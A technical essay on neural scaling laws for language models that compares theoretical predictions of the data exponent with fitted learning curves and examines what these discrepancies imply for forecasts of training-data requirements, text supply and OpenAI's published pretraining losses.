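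Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) found much higher values in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, using the same type of estimator on vectors from published GPT-2 models, but taking them from the middle layers instead of the last. The estimates were 23 for TinyStories, 32 for the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103, and 45 for OpenWebText. TinyStories and OpenWebText rank in the same order as in Havrilla and Liao's study, but even the TinyStories value is higher than their estimate for OpenWebText. The effect of model size also differed. The median estimate for OpenWebText fell from 49.8 in the smallest GPT-2 model (width 768) to 43.9 in the largest (width 1,600). Zoubeirou a Mayaki regards the estimates as a coarse proxy for the complexity of the data, because they depend on the representation.

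The highest estimate is at least 90 dimensions, for GPT-type models, whereas the 4/d theory needs 53. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) plots these models only as a lower bound because estimates of large dimensions are very uncertain. The check therefore doesn't settle whether the theory holds for text.

| Estimate | Intrinsic dimension d | 2/(2 + d) | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
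|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and Liao, tokens near position 1,024 | 12.9 | 0.134 | 175 times |
| Havrilla and Liao, OpenWebText, width 768 | 15.6 | 0.114 | 440 times |
| Havrilla and Liao, OpenWebText, width 1,536 | 18.7 | 0.097 | 1,300 times |
| Havrilla and Liao, The Pile, 12.8 billion parameters | 20.0 | 0.091 | 2,100 times |
| Zoubeirou a Mayaki, OpenWebText, middle layers | 45 | 0.043 | 12 million times |
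| Sharma and Kaplan, GPT-type models | At least 90 | At most 0.022 | At least 70 trillion times |

The choice of estimator adds to the uncertainty. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* compared dimension estimators on linguistic data. Only some reproduced the relationship between a text's estimated dimension and how well a language model compresses it in the information-theoretic sense.

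The final layer may also be the wrong place to measure. In the theorem, d is the dimension of the inputs from which the network learns the target function. Only a linear map and a softmax separate a final-layer vector from the predicted probabilities. Most of the learning goes into turning a context into that vector, and the contexts could have a much higher dimension. Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier work finding that the last hidden layer of an image classifier has the lowest dimension of any layer. If the same holds for text, measuring there yields the value of d most favorable to the theory.

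### Smoothness as a free parameter

The predictions also depend on s, which Havrilla and Liao assumed to be 1 but did not measure. With d = 15.56, an exponent of 0.28 would require s = 3.0 and an exponent of 0.37 would require s = 4.6, both outside the range of their theorem. Without an independent measurement of s, one could choose a value that offsets almost any error in d.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki's experiments show how this can happen. They used mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. The theory predicts the same exponents for these models as for ordinary ones if N counts only the parameters active for each token. The data-scaling curves fitted best with s = 1.5 for OpenWebText and s = 1 for the other two datasets, but the model-size curves fitted best with s = 0.5 for all three. Under the theory, the same s should explain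 both curves for a given dataset. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the difference to optimization noise, small samples and the cost of learning which experts to use, and treats s as an "effective" parameter.

The paper's main comparison gives a much closer match, but its empirical exponents are not independent of the theory. For OpenWebText, the paper lists an empirical data exponent of about 0.043 beside the prediction for smoothness s = 1, and about 0.062 beside the prediction for s = 1.5. An exponent fitted only to measured losses would not change with the smoothness that the theory assumes. The data also ranged only from 50,000 to 800,000 tokens, for a model with 8.4 million active parameters. A 16-fold range at that scale provides little evidence for or against a power law.

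### Dimensions read off published exponents

Havrilla and Liao also tested the theory's model-size exponent, 2/d, on the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found a looser match. Their OpenWebText dimension of 15.56 gives 0.129, well above the published GPT-2 value of 0.076, although they write that the predictions were too low. Their proposed explanations, under-training of the largest models and the entropy of the text, also suggest that the predictions were too high, because both flatten a measured curve.

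They then removed d from the test altogether by using the relation α = a/(1 + a), or equivalently a = α/(1 − α), to predict each fitted exponent from the other. This table recalculates their four predictions and adds the refitted Chinchilla exponents:

| Runs | Exponent entered | Formula gives | Havrilla and Liao print | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | a = 0.076 | α = 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.095 |
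| Kaplan and colleagues | α = 0.095 | a = 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| Chinchilla, published | a = 0.34 | α = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, published | α = 0.28 | a = 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | a = 0.348 | α = 0.26 | – | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | α = 0.366 | a = 0.58 | – | 0.348 |

The best match in the original table, a predicted 0.33 against a fitted 0.34, comes from an arithmetic error. The correct prediction is 0.39. The formula gives 0.33 if the data exponent is entered as 0.25 instead of the fitted 0.28. If this substitution caused the error, the match is circular, because the 0.25 was itself predicted from the model-size exponent. With the refitted exponents, the disagreement is much larger, and in every row the fitted data exponent is higher than the relation allows.

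Mixture-of-experts models provide a further test, because adding experts changes both exponents. Zoubeirou a Mayaki took the exponents from a published scaling law that includes an irreducible loss. With one expert, the model-size exponent was 0.182, which predicts a data exponent of 0.154, and the fitted value was 0.197. With 32 experts, the model-size exponent fell to 0.156, which predicts a data exponent of 0.135, but the fitted value rose to 0.265. The two exponents should rise and fall together under the predicted relation, but here they moved in opposite directions. The published law is additive, so its data exponent partly reflects models of fixed size, to which the predicted relation does not apply. That could explain why the fitted values are higher than predicted, but it does not obviously explain why the gap widens as experts are added.

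Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026) use the theory in reverse, to infer the dimension of text from a fitted exponent. In *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, they interpret network layers as solutions of a differential equation and derive a link between scaling exponents and intrinsic dimension. They use the formula d = 2/a, where d is the intrinsic dimension and a is a published model-size exponent, and obtain 26.3 dimensions from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and about 5.7 from Chinchilla's. They attribute the difference to under-training in the earlier study.

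Under-training may well contribute to the difference, but so does the formula each team fitted, since Kaplan and colleagues left out an irreducible loss and the Chinchilla team included one. Either way, the inferred dimension depends on how a team trained and fitted its models. Both studies used broad collections of English text, so it is hard to see how one could have more than four times as many dimensions as the other. If the exponent is 2/(2 + d), halving the excess loss takes about 18,000 times as much data with 26.3 dimensions and 14 times as much with 5.7.

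Calculating a dimension this way assumes that the theory is correct, so the result cannot confirm it. The calculation can only show an inconsistency, when two exponents from the same runs imply different dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues' model-size exponent implies 26 dimensions, and their data exponent implies 19. For the refitted Chinchilla runs, the corresponding values are 5.7 and 3.5.

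## A direct test using correlations and entropy in text

The intrinsic dimension of text depends on the model that supplies the vectors, and the manifold theory also depends on a smoothness that nobody has measured. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart avoid both problems by predicting the data exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer.

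### Deriving the exponent

Take all pairs of tokens that are n positions apart. For every combination of two vocabulary items, compute how often they occur at that distance, and subtract how often they would do so if tokens were independent. The results form a covariance matrix, which has 67 million entries for the 8,192-token vocabulary in these experiments. Its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. The derivation has five steps:

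1. The strongest correlation falls with distance as n^(-β).
2. A corpus of D tokens contains about D pairs at distance n, so an estimate of the correlation has a random error of order 1/√D.
3. The correlation stands out from this noise only if n^(-β) exceeds about 1/√D. D tokens therefore reveal dependencies up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)), called the prediction horizon.
4. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n falls toward a limit H_∞, and the gap shrinks as n^(-γ).
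5. A model that fully uses the context within the horizon, and nothing beyond it, has a loss equal to H_n at n = D^(1/(2β)). Its excess loss is of order D^(-γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore α = γ/(2β). The values measured on TinyStories are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, so ten times as much text extends the horizon 3.7-fold, and the longer context removes 35% of the excess loss.

Step 5 assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within the horizon. Suppose that, once a dependency is detectable, the error in using it falls as D^(-δ). If δ is larger than γ/(2β), most of the remaining error comes from distances near the horizon, and that error shrinks at the same rate as the entropy gap. If δ is smaller, most of the error comes from short distances, the data exponent is δ, and the text statistics give only an upper limit on it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect this second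 case with shallow networks and with n-gram models, which count what followed each string of n tokens, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with n.

### Measurements on TinyStories and WikiText

Counting pairs in the text gives an estimate of β, but counting cannot provide γ because most long contexts occur only once. To estimate γ, the team trained transformers and recorded L_n, the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context. L_n cannot be lower than H_n, and for short contexts it stopped changing as the training set grew. The team fitted a power law to L_n for the largest training set, using only the context lengths where it had stopped changing.

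| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Context lengths used for γ | 1 to 16 tokens | First three points of the curve |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Distances used for β | 1 to 200 tokens | 1 to 32 tokens |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
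| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

Estimating γ from trained models does not make the test circular, because γ describes how one model's loss changes with context, while the learning curve compares models trained on different amounts of text. But a weakness of the models can affect both. If even the best-trained model makes poor use of longer contexts, L_n falls too slowly and the estimate of γ is too low. The team found consistent values with several transformer designs, Mamba (a network without attention) and an n-gram method, so a flaw specific to one architecture is unlikely.

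WikiText is the weaker case. Its γ is estimated from three points, with a fourth used for the error estimate. Its correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones. The prediction uses the short-distance law because the horizon falls within 32 tokens for the amounts of data studied. This is reasonable, but the predicted exponent should change once a larger corpus pushes the horizon past 32 tokens.

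Almost all the uncertainty in both predictions comes from β. Within one standard error, halving the excess loss should take 33 to 56 times as much data on TinyStories and 65 to about 390 times as much on WikiText. The two values of β are statistically indistinguishable, so comparing the datasets mainly tests γ. With a shared β of 0.91, the predicted exponents would be 0.18 for TinyStories and 0.15 for WikiText.

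### Agreement with the learning curves

To measure the exponents directly, the team trained separate models on slices of each dataset, with maximum context lengths of 64 to 512 tokens on TinyStories and 128 or 512 on WikiText. The basic model had about 98 million parameters. For each amount of data, they checked whether a larger model did better and searched over learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes over the data. Most models made 8 to 20 passes. The results therefore concern the limit set by the data rather than the speed of training, which the one-third law describes.

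A model with a short maximum context stops benefiting from more data once the horizon reaches that maximum, and one with a long context is hard to train on very little text. The team therefore took the lowest loss at each data size across all context lengths, and fitted a straight line on log-log axes to the first 5, 6, 7 or more points. They used bootstrapping to estimate 95% intervals.

Every fitted interval overlaps the predicted one. On TinyStories, the team counts agreement only for fits with up to 10 points, although the intervals for 11 and 12 points still overlap the prediction slightly. The midpoint of the fitted interval falls from 0.186 with 5 points to 0.162 with 12, so the match is best when the largest datasets are left out. The team expects the loss curve to flatten in this way as the horizon approaches the maximum context, but an irreducible loss would also flatten it.

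Overlap on WikiText is weaker evidence of a match because the prediction is less precise. The predicted intervals extend one standard error in each direction, and a 95% interval for WikiText would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which includes Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 and all three exponents that Havrilla and Liao fitted. TinyStories gives a stricter test, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.21.

A second test checks whether the curves of L_n for different n have the same shape after rescaling, as they should if a model needs about n^(2β) tokens before it can use context at distance n. In that case, plotting n^γ·L_n against D/n^(2β) should make the curves coincide. They did on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when the team moved β outside its standard error. Moving γ outside 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories, or 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiText, also worsened the match. This is stronger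 evidence than a single matching slope because many curves have to match at once, though the team judged the match by eye.

LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with β near 0.65, almost four standard errors below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula gives a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore imply different values of β for the same models, and the team does not explain the discrepancy.

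The TinyStories exponent also differs from Havrilla and Liao's, which was below 0.15, while the fits here start near 0.19. Halving the excess loss takes about 100 times as much data at an exponent of 0.15, compared with 42 times at 0.185. Both teams fitted total loss, so the treatment of irreducible loss does not explain the gap. Havrilla and Liao fitted one line to a single model size (125 million parameters), whereas the newer study tuned each run, combined several context lengths and emphasized the early part of the curve. Model size is probably not the main cause, because 98 million parameters were enough for TinyStories in the newer study. The range of data fitted may matter more, since adding points moved the exponent toward the older value. Each theory agrees with the curve its own team measured, but TinyStories cannot confirm both predictions unless differences in experimental design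 explain the gap between the exponents.

### The missing irreducible loss

The derivation concerns excess loss, but the team did not subtract H_∞ in their fits. They fitted γ to the total L_n and the data exponents to the total loss. In the collapse, they multiplied all of L_n by n^γ, whereas the derivation rescales only the part above H_∞.

Both slopes leave out the limit H_∞, so comparing them is at least consistent. If the loss after training on D tokens equals the entropy at the horizon, and both slopes cover the same range of distances, the slope of the total loss is the slope of the total entropy divided by 2β, whatever the value of H_∞. The match therefore still supports the idea that more data lengthens the usable context. But without subtracting the limit, 0.185 and 0.141 are slopes of total loss and may be lower than the data exponent α. If excess loss made up half of the total,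 to take an arbitrary share, α would be 0.37 for TinyStories and 0.28 for WikiText.

The check on fast learning has the opposite inconsistency. For context lengths up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the team fitted L_n at large D with a separate floor for each n, chosen to make the log-log plot as straight as possible. All the resulting values of δ were above 0.185, as the theory requires. However, subtracting a floor makes a curve steeper, and the 0.185 comes from curves with no floor subtracted. A fair comparison would subtract a floor from both sets of curves.

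### Hilberg's hypothesis and longer contexts

Fitting entropy as a pure power of context length assumes that H_∞ is zero. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed this in 1990, after re-examining experiments in which Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text. According to *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026), Hilberg argued that the total entropy of a text grows as the square root of its length. The entropy of each new letter would then fall as n^(-1/2), so γ would be 0.5. Shannon's data extended to only about 100 letters.

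Later versions of Hilberg's hypothesis allow a positive H_∞ and an exponent other than one half. The total entropy of n tokens is then H_∞·n plus a term that grows as n raised to a power called the Hilberg exponent. Differentiating that term gives a Hilberg exponent of 1 − γ. The measured γ values therefore correspond to Hilberg exponents of 0.68 for TinyStories and 0.74 for WikiText.

Lufkin and colleagues measured γ without knowing H_∞ by comparing a model's loss on the same passage with C bytes of context and with 2C. H_∞ is the same in both cases and cancels, so the improvement from doubling the context should fall as C^(-γ). They used four published Qwen and Llama models on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents. The improvement followed a power law over a roughly thousandfold range of context lengths, with γ between 0.27 and 0.38. A second method, based on the information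 that adjacent passages share, gave 0.34 to 0.44.

Replacing the uncorrected γ in the formula with these values, and taking β between 0.88 and 0.94, gives a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.25. This estimate is rough because β comes from different texts and much shorter distances. The range includes the 0.16 and 0.20 that Videau and colleagues estimated for models of unlimited size, which is the case the theory describes. It is below both Chinchilla exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, which partly reflect models of fixed size.

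Other measurements of how the influence of earlier text fades give different values. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found that across ten corpora this influence falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance. When the influence is expressed in nats, the average exponent is 1.18. If this measure corresponds to the drop in entropy from one more token of context, the exponent should be 1 + γ, so γ would be 0.18 and the data exponent about 0.10. It is uncertain whether the two quantities are the same, but the result clearly depends on how influence is defined.

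Not every kind of training text has a single γ. Lufkin and colleagues found that in program code, the benefit of doubling the context stays about the same up to roughly a kilobyte and then declines. In formal Lean proofs, the benefit peaks at a few hundred bytes. A constant γ/(2β) cannot describe these corpora over the whole range, and code is common in language-model training data.

The tests of the formula itself cover only short distances. At the largest training sets, the horizon was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the horizon from 30 to 1,000 tokens would take about 480 times as much text, and extending it to 100,000 tokens would take 1.6 million times as much. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the entropy of English continues to fall with context up to at least 10,000 characters,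 so distant text does contain useful information. But that does not show that a model learns to use distant context as quickly as it learns to use a neighbouring sentence.

In *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド* (2026), a set of slides on the paper, Kai Nakaishi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, describes the derivation as a considerable success but notes its short horizon and asks what happens when structures larger than a sentence become important. Nakaishi adds that both premises remain unexplained: that language models learn a structure almost as soon as its correlations are detectable, and that the statistics of language follow power laws. The first premise does not hold for all learners, since convolutional networks can learn some hierarchical grammars faster than these correlations would allow.

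### Other predictions from text statistics

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, obtains a weaker result without assuming anything about correlations. If entropy approaches its limit as n^(-γ), then the excess loss of a model that has seen D tokens of a text cannot fall faster than D^(-γ) on the worst-case later stretch. The data exponent is therefore at most γ. The formula γ/(2β) satisfies this bound whenever β is at least 1/2, and with the measured values it gives an exponent a little over half of γ. To predict the exponent itself, a theory would need another assumption in place of the one about correlations.

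The bound depends on γ. Dębowski cites a Hilberg exponent of about 0.8 from text compression, which limits the data exponent to 0.2. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 is within this limit, but the Chinchilla exponents exceed it. However, according to Lufkin and colleagues, the compression study measured how a compressor with a short, fixed context improved as it processed more text. That is closer to a learning curve than to a measurement of γ. Lufkin and colleagues' own values of γ would put the limit between 0.27 and 0.44.

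Dębowski also derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Zipf's law for an idealized source in which each token reveals one fact. The derivation relies on the same kind of frequency law as Hutter's memorization model, which gives a positive exponent only if frequencies fall faster than 1/rank. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, found that real word frequencies fall slightly more slowly than that, as rank^(-0.935) on WikiText-2 and rank^(-0.944) on OpenWebText. Their theory uses word frequencies to predict how error depends on embedding width in a model that uses only the previous word. When frequencies fall this slowly, the theory predicts that widening the embedding hardly helps until its width is comparable to the vocabulary size.

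Song, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling as Progressive Coverage of a Predictive Contribution Spectrum*, replace word frequencies with a statistic of longer strings. They group strings that end at exactly the same places in a corpus. Each group's score is its frequency multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of tokens that follow it and the distribution of tokens in the whole corpus. A group scores highly if it is common and helps greatly in predicting the next token. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives the "predictive contribution spectrum", and they hypothesize that more data lets a model learn further down the list.

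Song and colleagues trained a small transformer on five amounts of text, from 100,000 to 2 million tokens, from each of 12 corpora. The slope of the spectrum between ranks 1,000 and 100,000 explained 83% of the variation in the fitted data exponents. This test covers more corpora than the γ/(2β) test, but it shows only a correlation and cannot predict the exponent from the spectrum alone. They settled on this statistic after trying several others on such data, so the 83% is probably too high. The exponents again describe total loss, over only a 20-fold range of data.

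Song and colleagues' second result is weaker than it looks. They converted each loss into a rank in the spectrum, meaning how far down the list the model had apparently learned, and found that the logarithm of this rank rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data (R² = 0.96). But they defined excess loss as the difference from the lowest of the five losses, so the highest loss maps to rank 1 and the lowest to the end of the list, whatever the model has learned. This usually fixes two of the five points in each corpus. They acknowledge that part of the straight line follows from this construction.

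Even a correct spectrum might not determine the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that learns independent components of a task one at a time, and shows that its error depends on the order in which it learns them. Suppose the importance of the j-th component falls as j^(-1.6), and after learning N components the learner has only about the first N^0.25 without a gap. The error can then fall with any exponent from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which later components it has learned. That range covers most of the exponents in dispute, so a theory of this kind also needs evidence that models learn the components roughly in order of importance.

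## What the mismatches do to forecasts of data requirements

To forecast a data requirement, researchers take a fitted learning curve and solve it for the number of tokens. For a target loss L and a model so large that its size adds no loss, the answer is

D = (B / (L − E))^(1/α)

The data requirement depends on all three constants, so a higher data exponent does not always mean a smaller requirement. The two fits to the Chinchilla runs give very different requirements for the same target, and the fit with the higher exponent gives the larger one.

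### Two forecasts from the same runs

The original constants, before rounding, are E = 1.6934, B = 410.7 and α = 0.2849. The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* has E = 1.8172, B = 2,085 and α = 0.3658. A target loss of 1.85 nats is 0.157 nats above the original E, and reaching it would take 1.0 trillion tokens under the original constants. With the refitted constants, the target is only 0.033 nats above E, and reaching it would take 13.5 trillion tokens.

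| Target loss (nats) | Tokens needed, original constants | Tokens needed, refit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 95 billion | 123 billion | 1.3 |
| 1.90 | 380 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.8 |
| 1.85 | 1.0 trillion | 13.5 trillion | 13.5 |
| 1.82 | 2.1 trillion | 11,000 trillion | about 5,400 |
| 1.80 | 3.9 trillion | Unreachable | – |

If both curves had the same excess loss at a trillion tokens, the refit's higher exponent would mean less data was needed from there on. But the refit also has a higher irreducible loss, so a target of 1.85 nats is close to the lowest loss it allows, and a target of 1.80 is below it. The predicted losses differ much less than the data requirements. At a trillion tokens, they are 1.85 and 1.90 nats, a 3% difference.

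The largest run used in the refit had 318 billion tokens. The forecasts nearly agree on the data needed for a loss of 2.00, which is within the range of the runs, but they diverge beyond that range. Under the refit, a loss of 1.85 requires more than 40 times as many tokens as the largest run.

The uncertainty in the refit is just as serious. The standard error of E is 0.03, almost as large as the distance between E and the target. With the other constants fixed, lowering E by 0.03 cuts the requirement to 2.3 trillion tokens, and raising it by 0.03 increases the requirement to about 11,000 trillion. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because E, B and α change together when researchers refit the curve. But when the refit includes the five outlying runs, E is 1.89, and under that fit no amount of data would bring the loss down to 1.85.

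With the original constants, a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, needs about 16 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 1.85. With the refit, no amount of data is enough for a model with fewer than 960 billion parameters. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens (N·D), the combination that reaches 1.85 with the least computation is 117 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens with the original constants. With the refit, it is 6.5 trillion parameters and 96 trillion tokens, which takes about 630 times as much computation.

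### What bounds and theories could contribute

Worst-case bounds can't replace these fits because they can greatly overestimate the data that text requires, as the VC formula does for a model of GPT-2's width. Theorems also seldom give useful constants. If the bound is C·n^(-1/2), doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error.

Compression bounds do have known constants, but researchers can calculate the bounds only after training the model. Finzi and colleagues computed one that allows a gap of up to 1.8 nats between training and test loss. The two Chinchilla forecasts differ by about 0.05 nats at a trillion tokens, so this bound is too loose to help choose between them.

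A theory that predicted the exponent would give a reason to trust the curve outside the range of the runs. A good fit to runs of up to 318 billion tokens does not show that the same exponent holds up to 13.5 trillion. Barkeshli and colleagues note that the additive formula has no strong theoretical basis and in some cases conflicts with theoretical results for simple models. A theory that derived α from a property of the text or of training would also indicate where the power law should end. For example, the theory based on correlations in text predicts a different exponent on WikiText once models use dependencies more than about 32 tokens apart. Barkeshli and colleagues add that researchers who knew what sets the exponents might also learn how far they can raise them.

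Knowing α would also help determine E, since much of the uncertainty comes from estimating the two together. Suppose a theory established that α is exactly 1/3. If we fit a power law with that exponent to each fit's predicted losses at 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, E is 1.75 for the original constants and 1.79 for the refit. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would then take 1.6 trillion and 5.0 trillion tokens, respectively, so the forecasts would differ by a factor of about 3 instead of 13.5.

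No current theory can forecast data requirements for text with much confidence, because the predicted exponents depend on quantities that are hard to measure, such as smoothness.

### The supply of text

In the Epoch AI study *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the figure for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text several times. They expected the largest training sets to match the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

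Under the original Chinchilla constants, reaching a loss of 1.85 would take far less data than this stock contains. Under the refit, it would take about 5% of the stock with a model of unlimited size, and about a third with the finite model size that minimizes compute. Reaching a loss of 1.82 under the refit would take more than ten times the upper estimate of the stock.

The size of the stock has little effect on the lowest loss developers can reach. With the original constants, an unlimited model trained on 100 trillion tokens has 0.042 nats of excess loss, and one trained on 1,000 trillion has 0.022. The refit gives 0.016 and 0.007. Tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the predicted loss by at most 0.02 nats, whereas the two fits differ by 0.10 nats at 300 trillion tokens, mostly because their values of E differ.

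Repeating text stretches the supply, but each repetition is worth less than the one before. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a law that replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(-R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes over the text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, close to the factor of 4 that new text would give. The factor is 10.6 for sixteen passes and 15.2 for forty, and it never exceeds 16.4.

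By this law, a developer with one trillion distinct tokens could reach the equivalent of 13.5 trillion in about 27 passes, using twice the computation that new text would need. But under a similar formula, extra parameters help less when distinct text is scarce, so this developer could not get the benefit of the unlimited model size that the forecast assumes. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would count that repetition twice.

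The limit of 16.4 depends on how developers train. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best use of 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, adding passes and parameters eventually made the models overfit. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimated by extrapolation that, with unlimited computation, their best method would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss.

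Their fits predict that this advantage persists with more data. If the advantage is constant, it would change B but not α, and would reduce the refit's requirement from 13.5 trillion tokens to 2.6 trillion. But the experiment used about 67,000 times less text, so this is a much larger extrapolation than the one from the Chinchilla runs.

### Training limited by steps

All of these comparisons assume that the amount of text limits the loss, but Liu and Gore argue that it may not. In their account, the loss depends on training time τ (the summed learning rates) and falls with D only because ordinary pretraining uses new text at every step. They suggest that once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could reduce the loss further by taking more steps, possibly on text the model has already seen.

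If they are right, a forecast should state a number of steps. With their exponent of one third, halving the part of the loss due to limited training takes eight times as much training time, whether or not the text is new. A shortage of text would then matter much less, but the longer training would still require more computation.

The results for up to four passes over the same text fit this view. But if only the number of steps mattered, forty passes would be equivalent to one pass over forty times as much distinct text, and under the fitted law they are equivalent to one pass over 15 times as much. Liu and Gore could reply that the repeated datasets were not varied enough, but they do not say how much distinct text is enough, so the claim is hard to refute without further experiments.

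A useful experiment would vary only the number of distinct tokens, keeping the model, batch size and learning-rate schedule fixed. Liu and Gore's account implies that the loss would stay almost constant until that number fell below some threshold. Repeating the experiment with longer runs would show whether the threshold stays the same or rises with the length of training. If it rises in proportion to training length, distinct text is a limit after all.

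Another test would be to train once through the same text with different batch sizes. Liu and Gore take the best learning rate to be proportional to the square root of the batch size. Cutting the batch to a quarter then gives four times as many steps at half the learning rate, which doubles τ. By the one-third law, the part of the loss due to limited training should fall by 21%. If only the amount of text matters, that part should stay the same. However, smaller batches also give noisier gradients, which could cancel some of the gain.

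Batch size also makes published exponents harder to interpret. Developers usually increase the batch as they train on more text, though less than in proportion. If they scale it with the square root of D, τ grows only as D^(3/4), and a time exponent of 1/3 appears as a data exponent of 1/4. Liu and Gore expect good tuning to keep τ roughly proportional to D, but a fitted data exponent somewhat below 1/3 would not by itself refute them.

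### OpenAI's loss record

A data forecast also assumes that B and E stay the same, but recent evidence suggests they may not. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that developers use such losses as a shared measure of progress. The figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as cross-entropy losses (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

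The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are far below the Chinchilla E of 1.69 or 1.82 because the test text is different, so they do not show that a model has beaten that limit.

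In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

On a fixed learning curve, if developers multiply their data by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the annual fall in nats gets smaller. The acceleration therefore means that either the growth or the curve changed. Data or model size may have grown faster, better methods may have lowered B, the training mixture may have moved closer to the test text, or α may have risen.

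The record lists dates rather than amounts of data, so it cannot be used to separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would still mix several model sizes and training methods, whereas estimating α requires runs that differ only in D.

A rough calculation suggests that α is not the main cause. The annual fall in loss is about α times the excess loss times the yearly growth in ln D. Suppose, for illustration, that limited data accounted for 0.3 nats of the loss and that α was 0.28. A fall of 0.022 nats a year then corresponds to 30% more data each year. With the same α, a fall of 0.156 nats would require the amount of data to grow more than sixfold each year. If data growth stayed at 30% instead, α would have to rise sevenfold to about 2, well above the exponents of 1/2 to 1 that theory predicts for models of fixed size. The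 0.3 nats is arbitrary, but the sevenfold increase does not depend on it.

Better algorithms can change the curve's exponent as well as its level, though they probably change the exponent much less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A constant saving would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope on log-log axes. The growing saving makes the curve steeper, but it raises the exponent for computation by only 11%, for example from 0.18 to 0.20.

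The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and computing capacity within a few months. If so, the slow line understates the usual rate of decline and the fast line overstates it. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the average fall was roughly 0.06 a year, between the two fitted rates. gw does not claim to have proved this account, but argues that any other explanation should have to improve on it.

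Some of the change may also come from the measurement. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and uncorrected losses would hide some of the earlier progress. The post also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out sample is small. Its author doubts that an artifact explains the result.

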